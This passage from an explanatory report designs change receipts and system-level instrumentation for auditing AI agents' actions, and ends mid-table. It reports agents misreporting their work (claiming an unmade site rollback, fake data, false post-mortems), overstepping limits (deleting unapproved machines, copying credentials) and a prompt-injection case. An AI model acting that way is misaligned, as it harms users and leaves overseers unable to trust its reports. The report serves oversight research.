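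In May 2026, an agent reportedly made the opposite error by claiming a repair it had not made. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673*, a developer asked an agent running Gemini 3.5 to fix an authentication problem, using a set of third-party rules that gave the agent more autonomy. The agent made sweeping changes beyond the fix. *Manipulated npm package triggers unsafe agent behavior* reports that it changed 340 files, adding about 400 lines and removing 28,745. The agent then pointed the website's traffic at a service that did not exist, and the site was down for 33 minutes. The developer restored the site with a manual rollback, but the agent allegedly claimed afterward that it had done so itself. Google had not verified the developer's account when the database recorded it.

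A false report that something has been repaired can do more damage than the original mistake. If the supplier agent told the manager that it had restored the three bank details, she would probably let the next payments go out.

### Concealment

The Gemini 3.5 agent also allegedly wrote false records of a consultation and a post-mortem of the outage. Such records are themselves side effects. Anyone who later used the project's files to find out what had happened would read about a repair the agent never made, and a manifest compiled from the agent's documents would repeat the false account.

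Lemkin made a similar complaint about Replit's agent. Before he reported the deletion, he wrote that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (a check on one small part of a program). He later said that it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is hard to tell whether the agent was concealing bugs or inventing data to keep a half-built application running, which would also have misled him.

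METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In 5 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive actions against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026.

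### Damage that agents admitted

An agent can do serious damage and report it accurately. Landymore's *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology* describes a user's claim that Google's Antigravity coding tool wiped a drive and then apologised at length. Replit's agent also admitted deleting data when asked, though it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

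An incident with virtual machines in OpenAI's system card mostly belongs here too. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines, labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. The model couldn't find them in the one namespace (a named group of resources) it searched, and then substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a code project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

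The summary records no false statement by the model. The model was at fault for making the substitution and for disclosing it late. In a third summary, GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another machine to restart a job, again without the user's authorisation. The monitor did not report a lie in that case either.

Damage that an agent admits and damage that it misreports need different remedies. A rule requiring approval before any change of target might have protected machines 5, 6 and 7, but it would not have prevented the false sentence in the research draft, because editing a draft is an ordinary action.

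An agent's admission is a useful lead, but it is still a self-report and also needs checking. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's case, one commenter argued that there is no point in asking an agent why it did something, because it will only play the part of a person answering. Another replied that the agent can at least reread the session, which may be long or hidden from the user, and can often work out what happened. The cases partly support both views. GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in its script once someone challenged it, and Jarvis produced the full list of emails on request. Gemini CLI reviewed its own commands but still gave a doubtful account of where the files had gone.

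### Records that would have shown the truth

In most of these cases, a fairly simple record would have contradicted the agent.

| Case | What the agent reported or implied | Record that would have shown otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The files were in a new folder | A listing of the folder after the first move |
| Ash, email | The secret was deleted | The message list on the provider's server |
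| Ash, names | The record was gone | The saved conversation, as well as the memory files |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, equation | The equation was computed and verified | The script and its output |
| Ash, monitoring | The job was complete | A list of processes running on the server |
| Replit, recovery | The database could not be restored | A list of restore points, or a trial restore |
| Gemini 3.5, outage | The agent had restored the site | The hosting service's deployment history |
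| GPT-5.6 Sol, machines | No false report recorded | The approved names set against the machines affected |

The action log would have been enough to expose some of these misreports. If the Gemini 3.5 agent never issued a rollback command, its log could disprove the claim that it had restored the site. Ash's log would have shown a reset on its own machine and no request to the mail provider to delete anything. But whether the Replit database was recoverable couldn't be determined from a log, because that depended on a backup system the agent had apparently not consulted. Gupta's case required checking the disk. WinBuzzer attributes the loss to the lack of a read-after-write check, which reads the system back after a change to confirm that it took effect.

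The scope of a record also matters. Ash offered to show the researcher the exact lines it had removed from its memory file. That state diff could have been accurate and still missed the names in the open conversation.

The equation is the hardest case for a manifest, which would list the edit with no sign that its content was false, as with the invented files in Guo and colleagues' tests. To find that out, someone had to read the script or run it again.

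The agent's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for these records. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect bad behaviour from reasoning alone, including in tasks with broken tools and impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often treated the fault as temporary or included a plan to disclose it. The final response might then present unverified work as finished, which a monitor that read only the reasoning could not see.

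### What the cases cannot show about frequency

Nobody can calculate a rate of misreporting from these incidents, because nobody knows how many tasks they came from. Lemkin and Gupta were two of a great many users, and their stories spread because they were dramatic. The incidents also exclude any false reports that nobody noticed.

Shapira and colleagues encouraged researchers to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often agents fail. They reasoned that a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and they did not document every failed attempt. Their results are good evidence that an agent can report a deletion that did not happen, but they do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter this.

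METR's 44 incidents are also a selected sample. Eighteen came from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Companies shared 2 anonymously, and the other 24 came from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which may only reflect that Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. The catalogue covers only deliberate acts against the user's intentions, so it would exclude an honest mistake like Gemini CLI's, however much damage it did. The 25 incidents in which agents deceived people therefore don't show that deception occurs in 57% of all agent incidents.

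Companies that report their own cases also choose which ones to publish. OpenAI published three summaries and says that the absolute rates of such behaviour are low. It warns that its internal results do not directly measure safety outside the company, partly because its staff heavily use the highest reasoning settings.

OpenAI's simulations are more useful for tracking changes over time, because they start from a sample of real conversations. The company had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations and used an automated system to label them. Replies that misrepresented whether work was complete were about 30% less common than with GPT-5.5. But most of those conversations were probably not long agent tasks. In a separate simulation of coding work by OpenAI staff, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously harmful actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than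 GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has since reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be weak evidence about false reports, since the GPT-5.6 card gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehaviour.

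## Choosing what each entry must contain

The evidence against those agents was in folder listings, mailboxes, scripts and deployment histories, and few people would search all of these after every task. A change receipt puts the relevant evidence in one entry. The entry needs enough detail for the purchasing manager to decide whether to keep a change and, if not, how to reverse it. Eleven fields cover most of this detail.

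### Identifying the change

A receipt needs a stable identifier for each object, one that stays the same when the object is renamed or moved. In the supplier task, record numbers are safer than names because some suppliers appeared more than once, which is why the manager asked for the merge. Identifiers also show when an agent has acted on the wrong object. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3, an entry reading "three machines deleted" would have looked correct.

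The operation field describes what happened to the object, whatever the tool is called. A "merge" tool may delete one record and update another, and the manager would undo these in different ways. Each merge is therefore listed as two changes, so 18 merges account for 36 of the 62 changes.

Recording the values before and after a change lets the user judge the change and restore the old value. For a deletion, the old value is the whole record, so an entry that gives only the record's name isn't enough to restore it.

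Each entry should include the time of the change, so that a reader can work out what else it may have affected. If a supplier's bank details changed at 14:07, any later payment to that supplier may have gone to the wrong account. The manifest should define whether this time is when the change happened or when it was recorded. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) dates each receipt by when the issuer recorded it, which may be later than the change.

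### Identity, permission and instruction

One change can involve several identities. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, requires each receipt to identify the human the agent acts for, the service account and the particular agent, along with the privileges each had at the time. Suppose again that a database rule overwrote the three bank details when the agent saved a merged record. Somebody would have to change the rule, because a better prompt would not prevent the same error. The manager would know this only if the receipt named the rule.

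The permission field records the access that allowed the change, which helps her decide whether to narrow that access. An agent that merges suppliers probably needs to edit names and addresses, but it may not need to edit bank accounts.

The authorising instruction is the part of the request that called for the change, or "none found" if there isn't one. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asked for a reply to a client's complaint email, and four of the 11 models also added a comment to the linked support ticket. The authorising instruction for the reply could be quoted from the request, but the comment would be marked "none found" because the user didn't ask for it.

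The agent should not fill in this field itself, since it could interpret "merge the duplicates" to cover almost any edit to a supplier record. Software approval cannot replace an instruction either because, as Toraman points out, an automatic rule that allows an action does not show that a person authorised it.

### Sent, accepted and confirmed

The outcome field should distinguish three states. "Call sent" means the harness dispatched the request. "Call accepted" means the receiving service replied that it had taken the request. "Effect confirmed" means a later check of the receiving system found the expected result. The last two are separate because a service can accept a request and still fail to carry it out, as when a mail server accepts a message and returns it undelivered an hour later.

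Some calls fail without changing anything. In a run described in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent tried to resolve a ticket but named the wrong person as the resolver. The system refused, and digests of its data (short fingerprints computed from the contents) were identical before and after. That attempt belongs in the action log because it changed nothing.

*TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents, rightly confirms an effect only when the tool and its arguments match what was authorised and the conditions for completion hold. It does not accept a dispatched call, a successful reply or the model's own statement as proof. Finding an order in the system, for example, would not be enough, because the order could be for the wrong item.

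A timeout shows why the three states matter. Suppose the agent orders the $49 add-on at 14:20:00 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have failed, may still be running, or may have gone through without yet appearing in the list of orders. The agent checks at 14:20:40, finds no order and buys the add-on again. If the first request completes at 14:21:30, the firm has paid twice, for a total of $98.

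In simulations from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, frontier models duplicated a write in 0.5% of runs where the reply was lost but an immediate check could show whether the write had gone through. They duplicated it in 56% of runs where the request was still in progress.

The same work proves that checking alone can't solve the problem without a limit on the delay. An agent that always finishes the job after a failed request must retry at some point. If the first request is merely late, the agent can have exactly the same evidence at that point, so it will retry then too and create a duplicate. A check is conclusive only from the time

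t₀ + Δ + λ

where t₀ is the time of the timeout, Δ is the longest the request can take after that, and λ is the longest delay before a completed change becomes visible. If Δ were 90 seconds and λ were 120 seconds, the agent would have to wait three and a half minutes. Few services publish a value for Δ.

Until then, the entry should read "sent, outcome unknown" and give the time of the last check. The receipt should also hold any idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In the simulation, offering keys on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or there is authoritative proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later.

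The wording around a key can affect how another agent continues the work after reading the receipt. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with an invalid one. The model retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under either label, and the study covered only four software tasks. Still, a receipt can easily avoid the problem by listing only the key for its own operation.

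An entry that records the wrong outcome can also do more harm than one that marks the outcome as unknown. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, and separately varied whether a database step had taken effect and whether the agent's receipt recorded success. When the step had taken effect, agents completed 48.9% of tasks with a success receipt and 38.5% with a failure receipt. When it had not, they completed 28.5% with a success receipt and 45.4% with a failure receipt, even though many agents did not trust the false success receipt and repeated the step in 53% of runs.

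### Reversibility and the source of the record

The reversibility field should give the steps for undoing the change, who can undo it and the deadline. With only a yes or no, the manager would not know that a refund expires in two weeks.

The source field shows where the evidence came from, which helps her decide how far to rely on the entry. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares receipts signed by the agent, by a proxy its operator runs, and by the receiving service. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs each receipt with a key the model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But the receipt only describes a call and its output, so the database's own history is a better source for the state of a supplier record.

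Sources can differ within a single receipt, and some fields will be blank. Toraman's terms for missing evidence usefully distinguish a claim nobody made, a claim without acceptable evidence, a question that doesn't apply, and evidence that doesn't settle the matter. A blank "before" value could mean that the object is new or that nobody captured its old contents, and only the second should worry the manager. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent claiming completion should name the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified, though they have not tested whether this improves people's decisions.

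### Two complete receipts

These invented receipts cover one of the three altered bank details and the purchase of the add-on.

| Field | Altered bank detail | $49 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Supplier record 0287, bank account | Order A-7731, one add-on licence |
| Operation | Updated | Bought |
| Value before | Account ending 4471 (full number in database history, version 6) | No licence and no charge |
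| Value after | Account ending 9020 (version 7) | One licence; $49.00 charged to the company card ending 2208; no renewal |
| Time of change | 3 March 2026, 14:07:32 | 3 March 2026, 14:20:05 |
| Acting identity | Database rule that copies bank details between sister companies, triggered when the agent saved record 0113 for the purchasing manager | The agent, using the purchasing manager's account at the add-on store |
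| Permission used | The agent's service account can edit every field of a supplier record | The store account can charge the saved company card |
| Authorising instruction | None found; record 0287 was not a duplicate | None found |
| Outcome | Effect confirmed: a database check at 14:09 returned the new number | Effect confirmed: the card processor lists one payment and the store lists an active licence (idempotency key K-19) |
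| Reversibility | An administrator can restore version 6; payments already sent need separate recovery | The manager can request a refund until 17 March; access to contacts needs separate removal |
| Source of record | Supplier database's change history | Card processor's payment record and store's order record |

In the first receipt, "Effect confirmed" means that the wrong account number is in the database. The field confirms only that a change took place, so a reader has to check the authorising instruction to see whether anyone wanted it.

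The action log could not have supplied the first receipt. It would contain the agent's save of record 0113 and nothing about record 0287.

### Files, emails and permissions

A record edit fits the eleven fields easily, but other kinds of change need different details. For a file, the receipt should give a version or content fingerprint as well as the path, because two files can have the same path at different times. It should also list who can open the file, which is the most important detail for the exported supplier list.

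The entry for a sent email has no "before" value. Its object is the message identifier, and its "after" value includes the actual recipient addresses and any attachments. An entry that read only "terms sent to supplier" would not show that the email went to the wrong firm. *Verify by Doing* (2026), which includes a rubric for judging agents' work, distinguishes a prepared draft from a delivered message. It also treats a lack of access to the final state as an unknown, not as proof of failure. For most emails, the sender's system can confirm that the message left and perhaps that the recipient's server accepted it, but not that anyone read it.

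An entry for a purchase needs to include the seller, the amount, the payment method and whether the purchase renews. It should record the outcomes of payment and delivery separately, since a completed charge does not prove that the seller delivered anything.

A permission entry should identify who gained access, to what, at what level and until when. From an entry that said only "Add-on connected", the manager could not tell whether the add-on can only read her contacts or also delete them. If she later withdraws the permission, that is a new change, and every system that enforces the permission needs to confirm the withdrawal separately.

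*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested what happens when a withdrawal of access does not reach every system. In one test, a database server denied the agent's next call, but a file server that had not received the withdrawal allowed a call that changed a file. In another test with incomplete delivery, agents went on to make 145 changes across 16 of 20 runs. An entry that recorded only "access withdrawn" would have been misleading in those runs.

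### What existing receipt designs leave out

Toraman's design builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a standard architecture for registering signed statements in logs that outsiders can check. The August 2026 version of the design is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) without its endorsement, and expires on 16 February 2027.

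The draft's "EXECUTED" verdict means only that the agent's system dispatched or attempted the action. In July, reviewers on the SCITT mailing list found that "real-world outcome" in the first version covered three separate claims. Toraman now distinguishes a person's prior approval of the exact action, a downstream system's report of the result, and an independent observation that the physical effect occurred. A receipt proves none of these, and the draft does not define a format for records that would.

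The receipt format also has no field for the object or for the values before and after, and a valid receipt cannot contain extra fields. A manifest builder would have to put those details in a separate record and link it to the receipt.

xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, has a different purpose, which is to help agents decide whether to trust a tool in future. That explains why an XAIP receipt records how long a call took but not what it changed. The July 2026 version is another individual Internet-Draft. It is intended to be informational and expires on 3 January 2027.

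XAIP's "success" field records whether a call met the agent's own criterion. A timeout counts as a failure, so a receipt for the delayed add-on order would record failure even if the store later charged the card. That may be fair when rating the store's reliability, but it is dangerous for someone deciding whether to order again. XAIP receipts also have no unique number, so two calls whose recorded values match exactly produce identical receipts. xkumakichi lists this as a known limitation of the format.

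Nexla, a data platform, creates a receipt every time an agent or person runs one of its tools. Nexla's *Audit & Receipts* lists fields that include who ran the tool, the tool's version, the policy decision and a result of "ok" or "error". There is also a row count, which gives the number of rows returned, not the number changed. A detailed view includes the tool's complete result, which would describe the change only if the tool reported it.

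The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases, but in more depth. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires a merchant to receive a signed mandate before completing an agent's purchase. An open mandate sets limits, such as a budget or a list of permitted sellers, and a closed mandate covers one checkout. The payment processor then signs a receipt, so the evidence does not depend on the agent. If the add-on store had used AP2, it should have refused the order unless the manager had approved a mandate covering the add-on.

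AP2 still lacks some of the information a manifest needs. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a payment receipt only two statuses, "Success" and "Error", with no status for a payment whose outcome is unknown. It has no field for delivery, and it would not cover the add-on's access to contacts. It also expresses prices in the currency's smallest unit, so $49 appears as 4900 and should be converted before anyone sees it in a manifest. Version 0.2 is not the final standard. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing payment specifications.

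| Detail | SCITT profile | XAIP | Nexla | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | Agent action | Tool call | Tool run | Purchase |
| Object changed | No field | No field | No field | Checkout and seller |
| Values before and after | No; hash of parameters | No; hashes of input and output | No; hash of arguments | Amount paid |
| Authorisation | Policy verdict and optional approver label | Optional signature from the party that delegated the call | Policy decision | Signed mandate |
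| Outcome | Verdict from the agent's system | Success by the agent's criterion | "ok" or "error" | "Success" or "Error" |
| Reversibility | Yes or no, with an optional rollback reference | No field | No field | No field |

All of these designs except AP2 record calls, so a bulk deletion would produce one receipt, just as it produces one line in the action log. The receipts are still useful evidence that the agent sent the call, and of the identity and permission it used. A manifest can link to them and take the resulting changes from the systems that hold the changed data.

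### One entry per change or grouped entries

The underlying data should have one receipt per change, because the manager may want to keep 18 updates and reverse three. But showing her all 62 changes separately would waste her time. The 54 requested changes could form three groups (deletions, updates and emails). She would then have 11 lines to read, one for each group and one for each of the eight collateral changes.

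A group should contain only changes with the same operation, authorisation status, outcome and means of reversal. Grouping by tool or table is riskier because it would again produce the line "21 records updated". The manager should be able to open a group and see its individual receipts.

Some problems appear only when changes are viewed together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes an agent booking a trip on a €1,500 budget. Each booking succeeds, but the total exceeds the budget. For a group of purchases, the manifest should therefore list the total as well as the separate amounts. Links between entries also help, such as one from the $49 purchase to the permission it led to.

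### Reads of sensitive data

A manifest could reasonably list reads of sensitive data. If the agent read the bank details of all 412 suppliers, the firm might want to know even though no record changed. But reads can't be reversed, and because agents read far more than they write, hundreds of reads would bury the eight changes that matter most.

The better compromise is to keep reads in the action log and put a short note, such as "Bank details read: 412 suppliers", beside the manifest when they include sensitive data. When information leaves the system, the receipt for the message or file should list the sensitive fields it contains. For example, the entry for the exported supplier list should show the manager whether the list includes bank details, without reproducing them. A search sent to an outside service should also have a message entry if it discloses information.

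### Keeping private content out

The values before and after a change are among the most useful and most sensitive parts of a receipt. If the manifest contained full account numbers, anyone who received it to check the agent's work could read them, even without access to the supplier database. Toraman and xkumakichi both forbid raw inputs in their receipts and use hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the data. Hashes are sensible for proving later that a value matches, but the manager can't restore an account number from its hash.

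Hashes also give little privacy when the original value is easy to guess. There are only 100,000 possible prices from one cent to $1,000, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. Even an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities. Toraman recommends using a keyed hash, because outsiders can't test their guesses without the secret key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires a random salt, which is extra data that makes guessing impractical. The protocol also shows each party only the parts of a mandate it needs.

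For the bank detail, the manifest can show the last four digits and link to the full value in the database's history. The manager needs her normal database permission to see the full value. The link works only until the old version expires, so the manifest should also give that date. If the database keeps no history, the builder has to save the old value in a protected store before the agent starts.

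Free-text fields need the same care, because a file name, an email subject or an error message can contain a customer's name or even a password. Toraman acknowledges that his format can't prevent someone from writing a secret into a text field. The software that builds the manifest should therefore remove such content before saving the entry, particularly if the entry will go into a log that doesn't allow deletions.

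## Capturing changes from the system instead of the agent

The receipt for supplier record 0287 came from the database's change history. Such evidence exists only if someone arranges to collect it before the task starts. The software that collects it, called instrumentation, can run on the agent's machine, between the agent and its tools, or inside the databases and services that hold the data. Where it runs determines which changes it can record.

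### Before-and-after snapshots

The simplest method is to copy a system's contents before and after the task and compare the two to produce a state diff, as a file diff does for a folder. For the supplier table, exporting a spreadsheet each time would be enough. The earlier copy has 412 rows and the later one has 394. Matching rows by record number shows that 18 are missing and 21 were altered. The earlier copy has the old values of all 39, including the three suppliers' correct bank details.

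Comparing snapshots doesn't show when a change happened, what caused it, or whether the agent made other changes and then reversed them. If an agent created a forwarding rule at 14:05 and deleted it at 14:50, snapshots of the mail settings at 14:00 and 15:00 would be identical, although 45 minutes of matching email had gone to another mailbox. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker can carry out critical steps between two snapshots and leave no evidence. More frequent snapshots leave less time between them, but still miss any change that is made and reversed in that time.

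Developers often use Git, the standard version control tool for code, to take snapshots. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git covers only selected files within one project. It skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite.

### A layered file system

A layered file system such as Linux's OverlayFS keeps the agent's writes apart from the original files by placing a writable upper layer over a read-only base. When the agent edits a file, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer and applies the edit there. When the agent deletes a file, OverlayFS adds a whiteout, a marker that hides the original. The agent works in what looks like a normal folder, and at the end the upper layer contains everything it changed.

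A single upper layer holds only the combined result, so it doesn't show which command made which change. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to fix this. Each time the agent creates, deletes or renames a file, or opens one for writing, YoloFS adds a line to a journal recording the operation and what was at that location before. After each command, it replays the command's part of the journal and gives the agent a list of the net changes. If the agent restores an earlier state, the journal keeps the abandoned changes. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files or discard them.

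The YoloFS evaluation used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 but judged the changes to be normal in the other three, including one where a setup script overwrote the project's configuration with default values. The user could still reject those changes because none had reached the real files. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short, whereas a real build can alter thousands of files.

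YoloFS is fast enough for ordinary use. In a test that repeatedly modified and rebuilt the Linux kernel, it matched the speed of a standard file system except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. Its main limitation is that it covers only files, so an email the agent sends goes out immediately, even while its file changes are held back.

### A gateway for tool calls

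A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. It forwards each call and keeps a copy of the request and the reply, which makes it a good place to produce the action log. The resulting log covers every connected service in one format and shows which agent made each call.

However, a gateway doesn't record what happens after a call, so it would miss the database rule that overwrote three suppliers' bank details. If the agent merged the duplicates with a script, the gateway might log only one call for all 36 changes.

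A script can also bypass the gateway by contacting a service directly, unless the network blocks it. Zhong and colleagues found a related weakness in 77 of their 290 reports, where rules on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to commands it ran in a shell. A gateway is therefore much more reliable when the agent has no other route to the outside.

### Database triggers and change data capture

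A trigger is a procedure that a database runs whenever someone inserts, updates or deletes a row. It can copy the old and new values into a separate audit table. According to the PostgreSQL manual (begriffs open source copy), a trigger runs in the same transaction as the statement that set it off. A transaction is a group of changes that succeed or fail together, so if the edit fails, its entry in the audit table disappears too. A trigger on the supplier table would also record the three altered bank details, because it responds to edits made by other rules as well as by the agent.

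Change data capture gets similar information from the transaction log, the record of committed changes that a database keeps for recovery. A separate program reads new entries from the log and passes them on. These logs usually don't contain a database's full history, so anyone who needs the complete state has to start from a copy of the tables (Andreakis, 2020, *DBLog*).

Both methods have gaps that depend on how the database is set up:

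- Emptying a whole table with PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command produces no change for each row. On the project's mailing list, a contributor named Michael explained that the command roughly just removes the table's files.
- Debezium, an open-source capture program, can't report changes to the structure of a PostgreSQL table, such as a deleted column.
- The log may lack old values. Documentation in Apache's code repository explains that their availability for updates and deletions depends on a setting called replica identity.
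- An account with enough rights can switch triggers off. The manual for Slony-I, a PostgreSQL copying tool, describes both a command that disables a trigger and a session setting that affects whether triggers run.

Customers of a hosted database usually have to use the provider's version of these tools. Salesforce's *Change Data Capture Developer Guide* (2026) describes a stream of change events for the records that companies keep on its platform. If the supplier table were on Salesforce, each update event would contain the new bank details but not the old ones, and each deletion event would have no field values. The manager would need a copy of the table made before the task to restore anything.

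The number of events can also differ from the number of changes. Salesforce may merge events when one transaction makes the same change to several records within a second, so the 18 deletions could arrive as one event listing 18 record numbers. When it can't produce the details of a change, it sends a "gap event" with little more than the record number and the type of change. If a transaction makes more than 100,000 changes, the events for the changes beyond that limit don't identify the records. Salesforce keeps events for three days and, in rare cases, permanently loses some.

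Salesforce recommends against using this stream for audit trails, but it is still useful for a manifest if the builder checks it against snapshots. Applying all the events to the first snapshot of the supplier table should reproduce the second, and any difference means an event is missing.

### Audit logs of hosted services

The emails, the forwarding rule, the add-on's access to contacts and the exported file are in services where the manager's firm can't install triggers, so the firm has to rely on the provider's audit log, a list of what users and programs did. These logs have become easier for software to collect. *Updates to Gmail log events* (Google, 2025) announced that programs could retrieve Gmail events through Google's reporting interface.

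The main difficulty is that events take time to appear in the logs. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a delay of a couple of minutes for Gmail and Drive events, but up to a few hours for events from OAuth, the usual method of giving an add-on access to an account. A manifest compiled ten minutes after the supplier task could therefore list all 19 emails but omit the add-on's access to the manager's contacts. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for its core services, including email and shared files, but doesn't guarantee a specific time.

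Records can also be missing permanently. Google warns that, in rare cases, some events might never appear in its logs. Microsoft notes that searches may not find mailbox events for some users, even with mailbox auditing on. A builder should mark the manifest as provisional until records from the slowest log have had time to arrive, and show how recent each source's data is. Without those times, the manager can't distinguish "no permissions changed" from "the permission log has not arrived".

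### Tracing inside the operating system

Programs go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. On Linux, an administrator can attach small eBPF programs to the kernel code that handles these requests and record each one. The kernel checks an eBPF program before loading it to make sure it will finish and won't access memory improperly. This tracing covers scripts and build tools whose actions a gateway can't follow.

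A trace can still be wrong. Houssel and colleagues explain that the kernel may refuse a request after the tracer has logged it, so a tracer has to record the outcome as well as the attempt. A malicious program can also alter a request, such as the name of the file it wants to open, after the tracer reads it but before the kernel acts on it. Of the 407 system calls (types of request to the kernel) in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one argument that can be altered this way. Attaching the eBPF program to the kernel's security checks gives better protection, because by then the kernel has made its own copy of the argument.

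#### AgentSight

Kernel events don't show why something happened. An agent that saves a report and an agent that saves a stolen file can produce the same event. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect these events to the agent's exchanges with its language model. Those exchanges are encrypted on the network, so it attaches to the functions in the agent's encryption library that send and receive data, where the text is readable.

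It then links the model's responses to system events in three ways. It tracks the programs the agent started and the programs those started, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and compares the response with the events, for example to find a file name that appears in both. A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

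| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code project | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. With only three runs each, a difference of about a second in the code-writing task could easily be chance, since an agent's run time usually varies.

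The evidence for AgentSight consists of three case studies. In one, a web page with hidden instructions tricked an agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified a likely attack. In another, AgentSight found an agent repeating the same failed web search. In the third, it tracked six coding agents and showed them waiting for files that other agents had locked. These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues did not report how many attacks it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

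#### Agent-Warden

An agent's influence can continue through a file that another program reads later. AgentSight's design does not specify how to follow such a link. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow it by marking processes (running programs) and files that the agent has influenced. The agent's process starts with a mark, which spreads by four rules:

1. A process that a marked process starts gets the mark.
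2. A file that a marked process writes to gets the mark.
3. A process that reads a marked file gets the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it gets the mark.

All four follow the same formula:

m′(v) = m(v) ∨ m(u)

Here u is the source of the influence and v is what it reaches. m is 1 if an item is marked and 0 otherwise, m′ is the value after the event, and ∨ means "or". For a write, u is the process and v is the file. For a read, u is the file and v is the process.

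In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed it. The mark survived because Agent-Warden attaches it to the kernel's internal record of the file, not to its name. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then used a small program to read the file. That program got the mark by the third rule and passed it to the monitoring script by the fourth. When the monitoring script wrote to its own log, Agent-Warden could trace that write back to the agent. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside the agent's application, could not trace the activity past the file.

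Cui and colleagues ran this test 30 times with each of two versions of the software on each of two machines, and all 120 runs reproduced the full chain. This is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but every run used the same prepared scenario with a known answer, so the test doesn't measure the detection rate for ordinary agent work. In a separate stress test, tasks took 0.2% to 1.1% longer on a desktop processor and 3.5% longer on a slower one.

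The marks spread easily. A process gets one even if it ignored the output of the program it started, and the formula never turns a 1 back into a 0. If an agent added one line to a shared file and a backup program read it, every file the backup program wrote afterwards would count as influenced by the agent. A mark is therefore a reason to investigate a change, and a manifest shouldn't list every marked file as the agent's work.

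Agent-Warden can also lose track of what an agent did. Its file marks disappear when the machine restarts, or when the machine runs short of memory and the kernel discards its stored record of the file. It doesn't cover network connections or some faster methods of reading and writing files. If the supplier agent saved the exported list on its own machine and a separate program uploaded it to the shared folder, Agent-Warden could link that program to the agent but would not record the upload.

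### The supplier task at each capture point

The table below shows how many of the 62 changes each capture point would record. The counts hold if a database rule altered the three bank details, the agent made one tool call for every other change, and each service logs the relevant type of event.

| Capture point | Records (39) | Emails (19) | Forwarding rule, permission and purchase (3) | Exported file (1) | Total (62) |
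|---|---|---|---|---|---|
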